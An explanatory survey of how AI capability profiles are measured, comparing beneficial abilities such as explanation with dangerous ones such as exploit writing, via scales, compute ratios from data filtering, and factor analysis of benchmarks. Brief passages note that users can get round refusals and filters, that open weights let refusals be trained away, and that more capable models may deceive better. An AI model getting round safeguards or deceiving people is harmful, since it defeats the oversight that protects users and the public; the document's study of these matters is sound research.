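# Capability profiles of AI systems: measuring and shaping the gap between beneficial and dangerous abilities

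## What a capability profile is, and what the gap means

An AI system's capability profile is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of task. Two language models can have the same average score even if one writes good software but explains medicine poorly and the other does the reverse. The pattern matters because some abilities are more beneficial or more dangerous than others. Beneficial abilities are those whose main uses help people understand, decide or defend themselves, such as explaining a test result honestly or finding a bug in a program before release. Dangerous capabilities are those that would materially help a person, or the AI system itself, cause serious harm. The usual example is helping someone make a biological weapon. The gap is how far a system's beneficial abilities are ahead of or behind its dangerous capabilities on a stated measure. Much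 of the research on capability profiles is about whether developers can widen that gap on purpose and how to tell whether they have.

### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Nobody programs its abilities by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such a model in stages.

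The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model learns to predict a huge body of text (or other data), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned much of what the text contained. If the text included virology papers, the model learns some virology, whether or not its developer wanted that.

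Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with particular skills and habits. Developers may show it worked examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Outsiders who have a finished model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and alter it.

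### From a list of abilities to a pattern of levels

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest definition of a capability profile. It informally defines a capability as the ability to do a particular type of task, and a capability profile as a collection of capabilities. This definition suits the paper's method, GRAM, which trains one model with modules that a developer can switch off. For example, a model with virology but not cybersecurity capabilities has a different profile from a model with both. The capabilities the developer wants to keep form the retain set, and those the developer wants to remove form the forget set.

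A list of abilities cannot show that one has been partly removed, however. Roland and colleagues therefore use a compute ratio to measure how much of an ability remains. They take an ordinary model, trained on everything, and find the point in its training at which it predicted text on the subject as well as the altered model does. A ratio of 0.3 means the altered model does about as well as the ordinary one did after 30% of its training. The ratio would be 0 if the ability were completely removed and about 1 if it were untouched.

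A fuller description gives every ability a level. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, but a benchmark score depends on the questions as much as on the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of difficulty. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover the length and unfamiliarity of the task. Ratings start at 0, and the top rating covers everything at level 5 or above. A model's level on a scale is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

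A model's ability level, unlike its test score, does not depend on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open-weight model, correctly answered 62% of the questions that relied mainly on knowledge of the natural sciences, which put it at level 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the score to below 40%. The level would still be 4.3, because the model would do as well as before at each difficulty.

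A profile is then a row of such levels, and it can explain why a system fails a task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities faces a task that requires (0, 4, 1, 0). It will probably fail, because the task requires level 4 on the second ability and the system has only 2. Its strength on the third ability does not make up for this. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same study, predictions from profiles were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1.

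Zhou and colleagues also found that the shape of a model's profile depends on how developers build it. Across the 15 models they tested, levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering gained instead in logic, abstraction and, more surprisingly, modelling what other people think. So training choices can affect some abilities more than others. The 18 scales can't show whether those choices can separate helpful abilities from harmful ones, because they measure general abilities, not specifically dangerous ones.

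### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do on a kind of task when someone has set it up and prompted it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A competent model can perform poorly because of a clumsy prompt or a missing tool. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

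A propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that propensities need to be measured differently from capabilities, because more of a capability never hurts, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The paper gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overly cautious system takes the certain $10, a reckless one tries for the $500, and only a system between the two picks the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

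A standard formula in psychological testing gives the chance of success at a task as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test taker's level, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The chance of success never falls as θ grows. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. This gives a hill-shaped curve, so success is likely when θ lies between the lower limit l and the upper limit u, and becomes unlikely on either side. Removing the upper limit gives the ordinary capability formula.

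In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. Methods for measuring propensities are still new. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method from four propensities to 28. They also tested whether a second language model could work out the limits that each test item's generator had intended, given only the finished item and the written scale for that propensity. It gave exactly the same limits for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues also suggest profiles that combine capabilities with propensities. A capability profile in the strict sense leaves propensities out, which causes problems when the comparison includes honesty.

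### Protective technologies first

The idea that society should care about the order in which abilities appear is older than language models. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called it differential technological development. He argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, but that people have some power over how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps over their sequence. He said they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them.

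Applying the same thinking to AI would mean sorting abilities instead of whole technologies. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes limiting abilities that pose major risks, permitting those that are generally useful, and encouraging those that help society manage the risks of AI. Examples of the last group include forecasting, policy analysis, finding agreements that benefit all sides, and teaching decision-makers quickly. The note describes AI research itself as the most worrying ability, because automating it could make all the others advance very fast. Governments and developers can act on such a classification in several ways, from subsidies to rules on training.

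Differential development is harder to apply to abilities than to technologies. A vaccine and a weapon are separate projects, so a government can fund one and not the other, but a language model's abilities grow inside a single network, largely from the same training. For example, the textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* says that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, and that their stronger reasoning may also make them better at deceiving people. In Bostrom's terms, a training run that improved every ability equally would be a neutral development, so differential development of AI abilities requires training choices that improve some abilities more than others.

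### Level, growth and access

Writers use "the gap" for at least three different things, and a claim about one of them can be true while the same claim about another is false. Suppose that a model stands at level 4 in explaining science and at level 3 in writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. A year later its successor stands at 4.5 and 4. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the two scales are comparable, which is a problem in its own right.)

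The gap in level shows which ability is higher at a given time. Explanation is higher in both years, by one level in the first and half a level in the second. Someone who looked only at the newer model would correctly report that the beneficial ability is ahead.

The comparison of growth is less reassuring. Exploit writing gained a full level while explanation gained half a level, so the dangerous capability is catching up, and at the same pace the two would be equal after another year. Bostrom's proposal concerns order of arrival, so applying it requires this comparison as well as the first. The tendency of abilities to rise together also matters most for growth. If a single statistical dimension, known as the general factor, explains most of the differences between models across many tests, developers may have little room to speed up one ability alone.

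The gap also depends on access, meaning who can use which ability. A developer might offer explanation to everyone but exploit writing only to security firms it has checked. It does this through safeguards, which limit what users can get from a model, for example by training it to refuse or adding a classifier that blocks certain requests. The gap is then wider for the general public than the ability levels suggest. That may not last because, as Roland and colleagues note, refusals and filters leave the underlying capability intact and determined users can get round them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can try to train the refusals away. The value of access also varies from person to person. It is usually measured as uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with the AI system than with the tools otherwise available. The same model might give a novice attacker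 a lot of uplift but an expert little.

### Why the two sides are different kinds of thing

Many AI abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both helpful and harmful ends, just as a locksmith's skill can open a door for a tenant who has lost her keys or for a burglar. Bengio and colleagues observe that systems that write working code also help create malware, and Roland and colleagues observe that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The labels "beneficial" and "dangerous" therefore describe what people mainly do with an ability, and some abilities deserve both. When a single ability has both labels, there is no gap in level or growth to measure, and the remaining question is who gets access to it.

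Honesty raises a different difficulty because a useful, honest explanation depends on a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. The model must know the subject and be able to explain it clearly, but it must also tend to say what it believes when a user would prefer to hear something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. Such a system can say false things if its beliefs are false, and a well-informed system can lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also separates honesty from accuracy. Among the models tested in early 2025, accuracy rose with training computation but honesty did not.

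Abilities and propensities are not always easy to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues classify recognizing what one does and does not know as a cognitive ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues classify the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism, as a propensity. A model that confidently invents an answer may lack the ability, have too much of the habit, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

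Exploit writing is a simpler case than honesty. A model that can write a working exploit but always refuses still has the capability, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can use it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore look for the best a model can do. A model's best matters less for honesty, because a system that tells the truth only when an examiner coaxes it is of little use to ordinary users. Subtracting an exploit-writing score from an honesty score would compare the model's best effort with its everyday behavior, and a developer could change the result by making the model more truthful under pressure, without changing any dangerous capability.

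## Ways to put a number on the gap

Even when both scores come from a model's best effort, they need a common scale before one can be subtracted from the other. Several measures of the gap are meant to provide such a scale, but they can give conflicting results about which ability is gaining on the other.

### One upgrade on four scales

In a hypothetical example, a developer upgrades a model. Its score on a test of explanation rises from 50% to 70%, and its score on a test of exploit writing rises from 5% to 15%.

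The simplest measure is B − D, the raw beneficial score minus the raw dangerous score. It requires only one model and two tests. In this case the gap was 45 points before the upgrade and 55 after it, because explanation gained 20 points and exploit writing gained 10. But percentages on different tests are not comparable. Zhou and colleagues point out that 70% on one set of logical reasoning benchmarks need not mean more capability than 50% on another, let alone 50% on tests of a different ability.

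Dividing the new score by the old one reverses the result. The explanation score grew by a factor of 1.4 and the exploit-writing score by a factor of 3. But ratios are very sensitive to low starting scores. A rise from 1% to 3% would also count as tripling, even if it came from two lucky answers in a hundred.

A third option is the difference in log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For explanation, the odds go from 50:50 to 70:30, so the log-odds go from 0 to 0.85. For exploit writing, the odds go from 5:95 to 15:85, so the log-odds go from −2.94 to −1.73. The gap therefore narrows from 2.94 to 2.58.

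Counting failures instead of successes reverses the result again. Failures on the explanation questions fall from 50 to 30 per hundred, a 40% drop, while failures on the exploit tasks fall from 95 to 85 per hundred, an 11% drop.

| Scale | Gain in explanation | Gain in exploit writing | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 10 | Explanation |
| Ratio of new score to old | 1.4 | 3 | Exploit writing |
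| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.21 | Exploit writing |
| Share of failures removed | 40% | 11% | Explanation |

Log-odds are popular because they have a meaning in the theory of testing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a version of the S-shaped curve from psychological testing to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They modelled a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's general capability, D here is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The log-odds of a score are therefore α(C − D), so a gain in capability raises them by α times that gain.

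Comparing log-odds can make an upgrade seem to favour exploit writing when it does not. If the explanation test had a slope of 0.85 and the exploit test a slope of 1.21, a gain of one unit in general capability would produce exactly the changes in the example. Anyone who compares log-odds across two tests therefore needs to know both slopes, and estimating them takes results from many models.

### What would justify a choice of scale

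Choosing a scale means assuming which gains are equally large. A gain from 5% to 15% is the same size as one from 50% to 60% in percentage points, from 50% to 77% in log-odds, and from 30% to 90% as a ratio. Deciding which scale is right requires linking scores to real-world outcomes, because mathematics alone can't settle the question.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a different gap, the one between leading developers and those with small fixed budgets. It compares two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants each piece to be right, so for her the benefit stops growing at 100%. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. If an agent fails each step of a task with probability ε, the longest task it can complete with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps.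 For q = 50%, that is about 69 steps at a 1% failure rate and about 693 at 0.1%. The same drop in failure rate therefore takes the first engineer from 99% to 99.9% correct and lets the second assign tasks ten times as long.

The same reasoning applies to the invented upgrade. Someone who asks for an explanation usually gets one answer and relies on it, so a natural scale is the number of people misled. The upgrade lowers that from 50 to 30 in a hundred. An attacker can often try again. If ten attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, the chance of at least one working exploit is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and the upgrade raises it from 40% to 80%. If each failed attempt risks detection, the chance of success on the first try matters more.

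Harm also depends on how much damage each success does. Fogelson and colleagues note that models could misbehave at a constant rate on a test while the expected harm grows, because more capable models can do more damage each time. A link to real effects also doesn't by itself produce a single number for the gap. Subtracting break-ins from misled readers requires a value judgement about how many misled readers are as bad as one break-in.

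### Comparing a model with other models

Another way to get a common unit is to compare each score with those of other models. The standardised score is z = (p − m)/s, where p is the model's score, m is the average score in a reference group of models, and s is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores vary. The gap is the difference between the two standardised scores.

Suppose the standard deviation in the reference group is 20 points for explanation and 5 for exploit writing. The upgrade then improved explanation by one standard deviation and exploit writing by two. If the group also included a few models specialised in hacking, the standard deviation for exploit writing might be 20 points, and the same upgrade would have improved it by only half a standard deviation. Standardised scores show how unusual a model is among its peers, but the result can depend on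 which peers are chosen. They also can't show whether the whole group has become more dangerous.

Residuals show only whether a model is better at something than its general ability predicts. An evaluator estimates general ability from many tests, either by fitting a curve, as Ho and colleagues did, or by principal component analysis, which finds the dimension along which models' scores differ most. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If general ability predicted 72% for explanation and 11% for exploit writing after the upgrade, the residuals would be −2 and +4 points, and the gap between them −6. That would be some evidence that the upgrade had favoured exploit writing in particular.

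Ho and colleagues found such residuals in real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that the two developers had optimised for different things. The method needs a lot of data (1,324 scores in this case), and its predictions were better for benchmarks with more results.

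A residual leaves out whatever an ability shares with all the others, so it helps show whether a training choice had a specific effect, but it is a misleading measure of danger. If exploit writing improves exactly as fast as general ability, its residual stays at zero even as the model becomes able to break into more systems.

### Effects of one skill and the order of thresholds

For some dual-use skills, evaluators can test the helpful and harmful uses in the same way, then divide the size of the helpful effect by the size of the harmful one. For example, researchers could have a model argue for true claims with one group of people and for false claims with another, and measure how far each group's beliefs moved. If beliefs moved by 6 points in the first group and 4 in the second, the ratio would be 1.5.

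Dividing the beneficial effect by the harmful effect avoids much of the trouble with scales, since both are in the same unit. It requires experiments with comparable people, topics and effort on both sides. But a ratio of 1.5 could come from effects of 0.6 and 0.4 points, which would hardly matter to anyone. The ratio is also unstable when the harmful effect is close to zero, because a small error in measuring that effect can double the ratio or make it negative. It also leaves out how often people use the skill for each purpose.

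When a fixed level of ability matters, one can measure the gap as t(D) − t(B), the date models reach a dangerous threshold minus the date they reach a beneficial one. A positive result means the beneficial ability came first, which would fit Bostrom's proposal about the order of technologies. Fogelson and colleagues argue that some dangerous capabilities do much of their harm once a model crosses a fixed line, such as reliably guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon. They add that this isn't true of all dangerous capabilities, since attackers may also benefit without limit from more speed or more targets.

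This measure needs no common unit, only a series of models tested over time and thresholds that someone has justified in advance. Its result can depend entirely on where the thresholds are. Suppose the beneficial threshold is 60% for explanation. If the dangerous threshold is 20% for exploit writing, the upgraded model in the example crossed the beneficial threshold first. If the dangerous threshold is 10%, the model crossed both in the same upgrade and the order is unknown. If it is 4%, the model crossed the dangerous threshold first.

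### The compute ratio

The compute ratio does not use test questions at all. It starts from loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, and converts it into an amount of training. Lower loss is better. Roland and colleagues calculate the ratio in four steps:

1. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on text from one domain, such as virology, about 100 times at equal intervals. The baseline has a fixed size, so the number of training steps s is proportional to the computation used.
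2. They fit a learning curve to these points, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α). Here A sets the height of the curve, α how fast loss falls, and s₀ corrects its start.
3. They invert the curve, so that any loss ℓ gives the number of steps after which the baseline reached it: s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.
4. They put the altered model's final loss into this formula, do the same with the baseline's final loss, and divide the first result by the second.

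Using the fitted curve for both numbers keeps the baseline's own ratio at 1 on average, even if the fit is slightly off. The curve also has no lower limit above zero, so an altered model that does better than the baseline gets a finite ratio above 1.

In a made-up example, A is 5, α is 0.1, s₀ is 0, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 5 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 1.99. An altered model has a loss of 2.51 on the same text. The baseline reaches that loss after (5/2.51)¹⁰, or about 1,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1.

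The conversion matters because loss falls more slowly as training goes on. In this example, a rise in loss from 1.99 to 2.51 undoes 9,000 steps of training. An equal further rise undoes only about 850 more and brings the ratio down to 0.015. The ratio also depends on the domain. If α were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same rise of about 26% in loss would give a ratio of 0.32 instead of 0.1.

Some researchers express the same idea as a slowdown. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text for a model trained on data with the medical words removed, which is a ratio of 1/7,000, or about 0.00014. If training the filtered model took 7,000 hours of computation, an unfiltered model would have predicted medical text equally well after one hour. The two papers' ratios aren't quite interchangeable, because Roland and colleagues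 follow one fixed-size baseline through its training, while Rathi and Radford use a series of baselines in which less computation also means a smaller model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a third form, the compute penalty, which is 1 minus the ratio. Its penalties of 95% and 99% on biology correspond to ratios of 0.05 and 0.01. The model with the 95% penalty retained five times as much training as the other, but the two percentages look close together. A 7,000-fold slowdown would be a penalty of 99.99%.

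The gap can be calculated by subtracting the forget set's compute ratio from the retain set's, but subtraction hides large differences between small ratios. If the retain set's ratio is 0.95, a 30-fold slowdown on the forget set gives a gap of 0.92, and a 7,000-fold slowdown gives a gap of 0.95. Roland and colleagues report results for the two sets separately and argue that no single metric can capture the aims of capability control, which also include cost and resistance to tampering.

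Equal ratios in two domains need not mean equal usefulness or danger either. Suppose a model has a ratio of 0.1 for both first aid and exploit writing. The first tenth of training may be enough to learn to press on a bleeding wound, which is most of what a bystander needs, but far too little to learn to write a working exploit, where one wrong line ruins the result. The ratio also depends on how capable the baseline model was. A tenth of a very capable model's training could leave more dangerous knowledge than all of a weak model's training.

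The slowdown in computation can be only loosely connected to performance on tasks. Rathi and Radford also filtered whole documents instead of single words, which produced a slowdown of only about 30-fold. The slowdown from filtering single words was more than 200 times as large. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical multiple-choice tests, so the difference between the methods could not be seen on those tests. A difference did appear when the models had to write out answers to medical questions.

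The ratio also doesn't measure how much training it takes to restore an ability. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained a model on data with the programming language Rust filtered out. When they put Rust back into the data, the model caught up quickly because its general progress had made Rust easier to learn. At three points along the way, it had trained on only 13% to 28% as much Rust text as an ordinary model had at the same accuracy.

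### Rates of growth and commensurate scales

Measuring a gap in growth rates places stricter requirements on the scales than measuring a gap at one date. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a related gap, between AI capability and society's capacity to control it, as the difference between two quantities that change over time. They stress that this difference can be calculated only with fixed and commensurate definitions, meaning that a unit on one side equals a unit on the other. They also say that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

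Suppose that models gain 3 units a year on a scale for explanation and 2 units a year on a separate scale for exploit writing. The gap appears to widen by 1 unit a year in favour of the beneficial ability. If exploit writing is measured in units half as large, it gains 4 a year and the gap appears to narrow by 1 a year, even though the models are the same. Changing a scale's unit can therefore reverse which ability appears to grow faster, while moving its zero point changes the gap in level but not the growth rates.

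The capability scale of Ho and colleagues has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Their curve fits the data equally well if one adds a constant to all capabilities and difficulties, or rescales them and adjusts the slopes to match. They therefore fixed the zero and the unit by convention, using a common-sense benchmark called WinoGrande. Two scales built separately, one from beneficial tests and one from dangerous tests, would have unrelated units. Putting all the tests on a single scale gives them a common unit, but it assumes that every test measures the same ability, so a gap can appear only in the residuals.

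An outside unit, such as hours of skilled work, is more promising. Ho and colleagues found that their scale closely tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. A gain of 0.55 units, about a year of progress at the frontier in their data, corresponds to tasks 7.6 times as long. Hours could measure both explanation and exploit writing, though an hour's worth of each need not have equal effects. The levels of Zhou and colleagues make different tests of the same ability comparable, but they do not show that a level of medical knowledge is equal in value to a level of hacking skill.

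In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of units by comparing proportional rates of improvement. They assume that error falls with training computation F as αF^(−β), so the ratio of errors in two domains is γF^(Δβ), where γ is the initial disparity and Δβ is the difference between the two rates. Doubling the unit of error in one domain changes γ but not Δβ. In one set of models, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions, so the ratio of humanities loss to science and engineering loss shrank from 1.29 to 1.03. Held and colleagues also found that models trained on one dataset predicted Singaporean English worse than Nigerian English at first, but better with more computation. The method requires a whole series of comparable models, and it fails if error does not follow the assumed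 curve.

Scales also have to stay fixed over time. If evaluators replace an old test with a harder one, or standardise each year's scores against that year's models, the scores can fail to show real growth.

Saturation, the point at which a test has become too easy to distinguish between models, has a similar effect. A model that scores 96% on explanation can gain at most 4 more points, however much its explanations improve. If its exploit-writing score rises from 15% to 45% in the same period, the dangerous ability will seem to be catching up even if both abilities improved equally. A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, early language models that would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 was much more capable. An exploit test that is too hard would likewise show no growth for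 years and then a sudden rise.

Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, but they do not restore the lost information. At 98% on a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.70, almost as much as the whole gain in explanation in the example. Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, and guessing distorts them. If the explanation test had four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. Correcting for this would turn 50% and 70% into 33% and 60%, and raise the gain in log-odds from 0.85 to 1.10.

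Uneven elicitation can change scores by as much as the effects under study. Held and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with different prompt formats. The highest score was 57.7% when models continued the question with the text of an answer, and 82.0% when they chose among lettered options. This 24-point difference from formatting alone exceeds the 20 points that explanation gained in the example. If a developer tunes prompts and tools for the beneficial test but runs the dangerous one with a bare prompt, the gap will look wider than it is. If the developer later puts more effort into the dangerous test, the gap will seem to narrow even though the model is the same.

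## How far the abilities of different models rise together

Models that do well on one test usually do well on most others. If skill at explaining and skill at writing exploits always improved together, developers could not change which was ahead just by building better models. To study how abilities rise together, researchers make a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences between models. Psychologists analyze people's scores on many tests in much the same way.

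### Finding a common dimension in a table of scores

The two usual methods are principal component analysis and factor analysis. The percentages in the following table are invented, and the last two columns come from a principal component analysis of them.

| Model | Mathematics | Explanation | Exploit writing | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 10 | −1.64 | 0 |
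| B | 40 | 30 | 5 | −2.03 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 25 | 1.22 | −1 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 20 | 2.05 | 0.5 |

Principal component analysis first standardises each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every test counts equally. It then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.59 for mathematics and 0.57 for each of the other two tests. The first component has a variance of 2.53, which is 84% of the three columns' total variance of 3. Because its weights are positive and nearly equal, it is close to a plain average, and researchers usually interpret such a component as general ability.

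The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0 for mathematics, 0.71 for explanation and −0.71 for exploit writing, so in this table it measures the gap between explanation and exploit writing, in standardised units. It accounts for only 10% of the variance, but it matters for safety because the first component alone can give the wrong ranking on exploit writing. Model D is better than model E at writing exploits and much worse at explaining, although E scores higher on the first component.

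A component mixes what the tests have in common with what is specific to each, including noise. Factor analysis separates the two. With a single factor, it models a standardised score on test j as z = λf + ε, where f is the model's level on the shared factor, λ is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on the factor), and ε is the part specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. In the table, mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two tests, which have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Loadings of 0.96 for mathematics and 0.84 for each of the others reproduce all three correlations. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variance the factor accounts for, which is 91% in mathematics and 70% in each of the others, or 77% on average. The first component's share was higher,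 at 84%, because it included some of the test-specific variance.

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers need a rule for how many components to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables of the same size and keep a component only if it is larger than the same-ranked component in nearly all of them.

### One dominant dimension on a 2026 leaderboard

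Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied these methods to the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Excluding models with too few scores left 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each being one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

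Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two benchmarks place the models, was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Its size was 9.53 on a scale where each benchmark contributes 1, while the first component of the random tables rarely exceeded 1.79. The second component's size was 0.91, below the random limit of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one component.

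Other researchers have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, although its data come from the same firm. Researchers agree much less on the number of smaller factors. Zhu cites one earlier analysis that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The two analyses used different tests and different rules for deciding which factors to keep.

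A dominant factor need not be a single underlying ability. Newer models tend to be larger and to have better training data, so many abilities could improve together without depending on one another. If two abilities each have a correlation of 0.7 with release date and are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.49 with each other.

Zhu tested how much of the general factor was a trend of this kind. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. Zhu then subtracted the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the factor analysis on what remained. When he extracted three factors, the first one's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points narrowly missed the 15-point threshold he had set in advance, and its 95% interval (−5.3 to 32.7) includes zero. With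 only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because developers have learned how to train them.

Size plays a similar role in older data. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that when ordinary factor analysis is applied to language models, the dominant factor tends to reflect the number of parameters. Psychologists' methods don't account for this because human test takers have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence the scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared.

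### When a single factor is not enough to predict scores

Four of Zhu's benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures. He tested in two ways whether these four measure something the other eight do not.

Zhu tested whether the four would form a factor of their own after the adjustment for date. They did not, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded most heavily on the same one, but so did a test of general knowledge and a test of hard coding tasks.

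Zhu tested whether a profile predicts scores better than an average does. He hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, using either their mean or three factors. He estimated the factors each time without the hidden scores. The mean explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the mean reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

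So one test found a single dimension, while the other found useful information beyond it. Zhu attributes this to the tests' different standards. The first counts a second factor only if it is larger than chance would produce in a table of 96 rows, while the second only requires predictions to be slightly but consistently better. The improvement in prediction was about as large for the other eight benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of a special ability for paid work. It appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

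This matters for the gap because a dangerous capability could differ between models without forming a factor of its own. None of the 12 benchmarks tests a specifically dangerous capability, so Zhu's results can't show how closely such capabilities follow the general factor.

### A single scale and what it leaves out

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks with the method of Ho and colleagues, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

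Epoch also calculates separate scores for some fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. It does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar index for cybersecurity, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing. These scores can show that a model is unusually strong in one field for its general level. But Epoch scales the mathematics and software scores to match the general index, so they can't show whether a field is improving faster than general ability.

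Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham, applied principal component analysis to nearly the same data to look for variation that the single number does not capture. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. That is well below Zhu's 79.4%, perhaps because Burnham used more varied benchmarks and filled in many missing scores from similar models.

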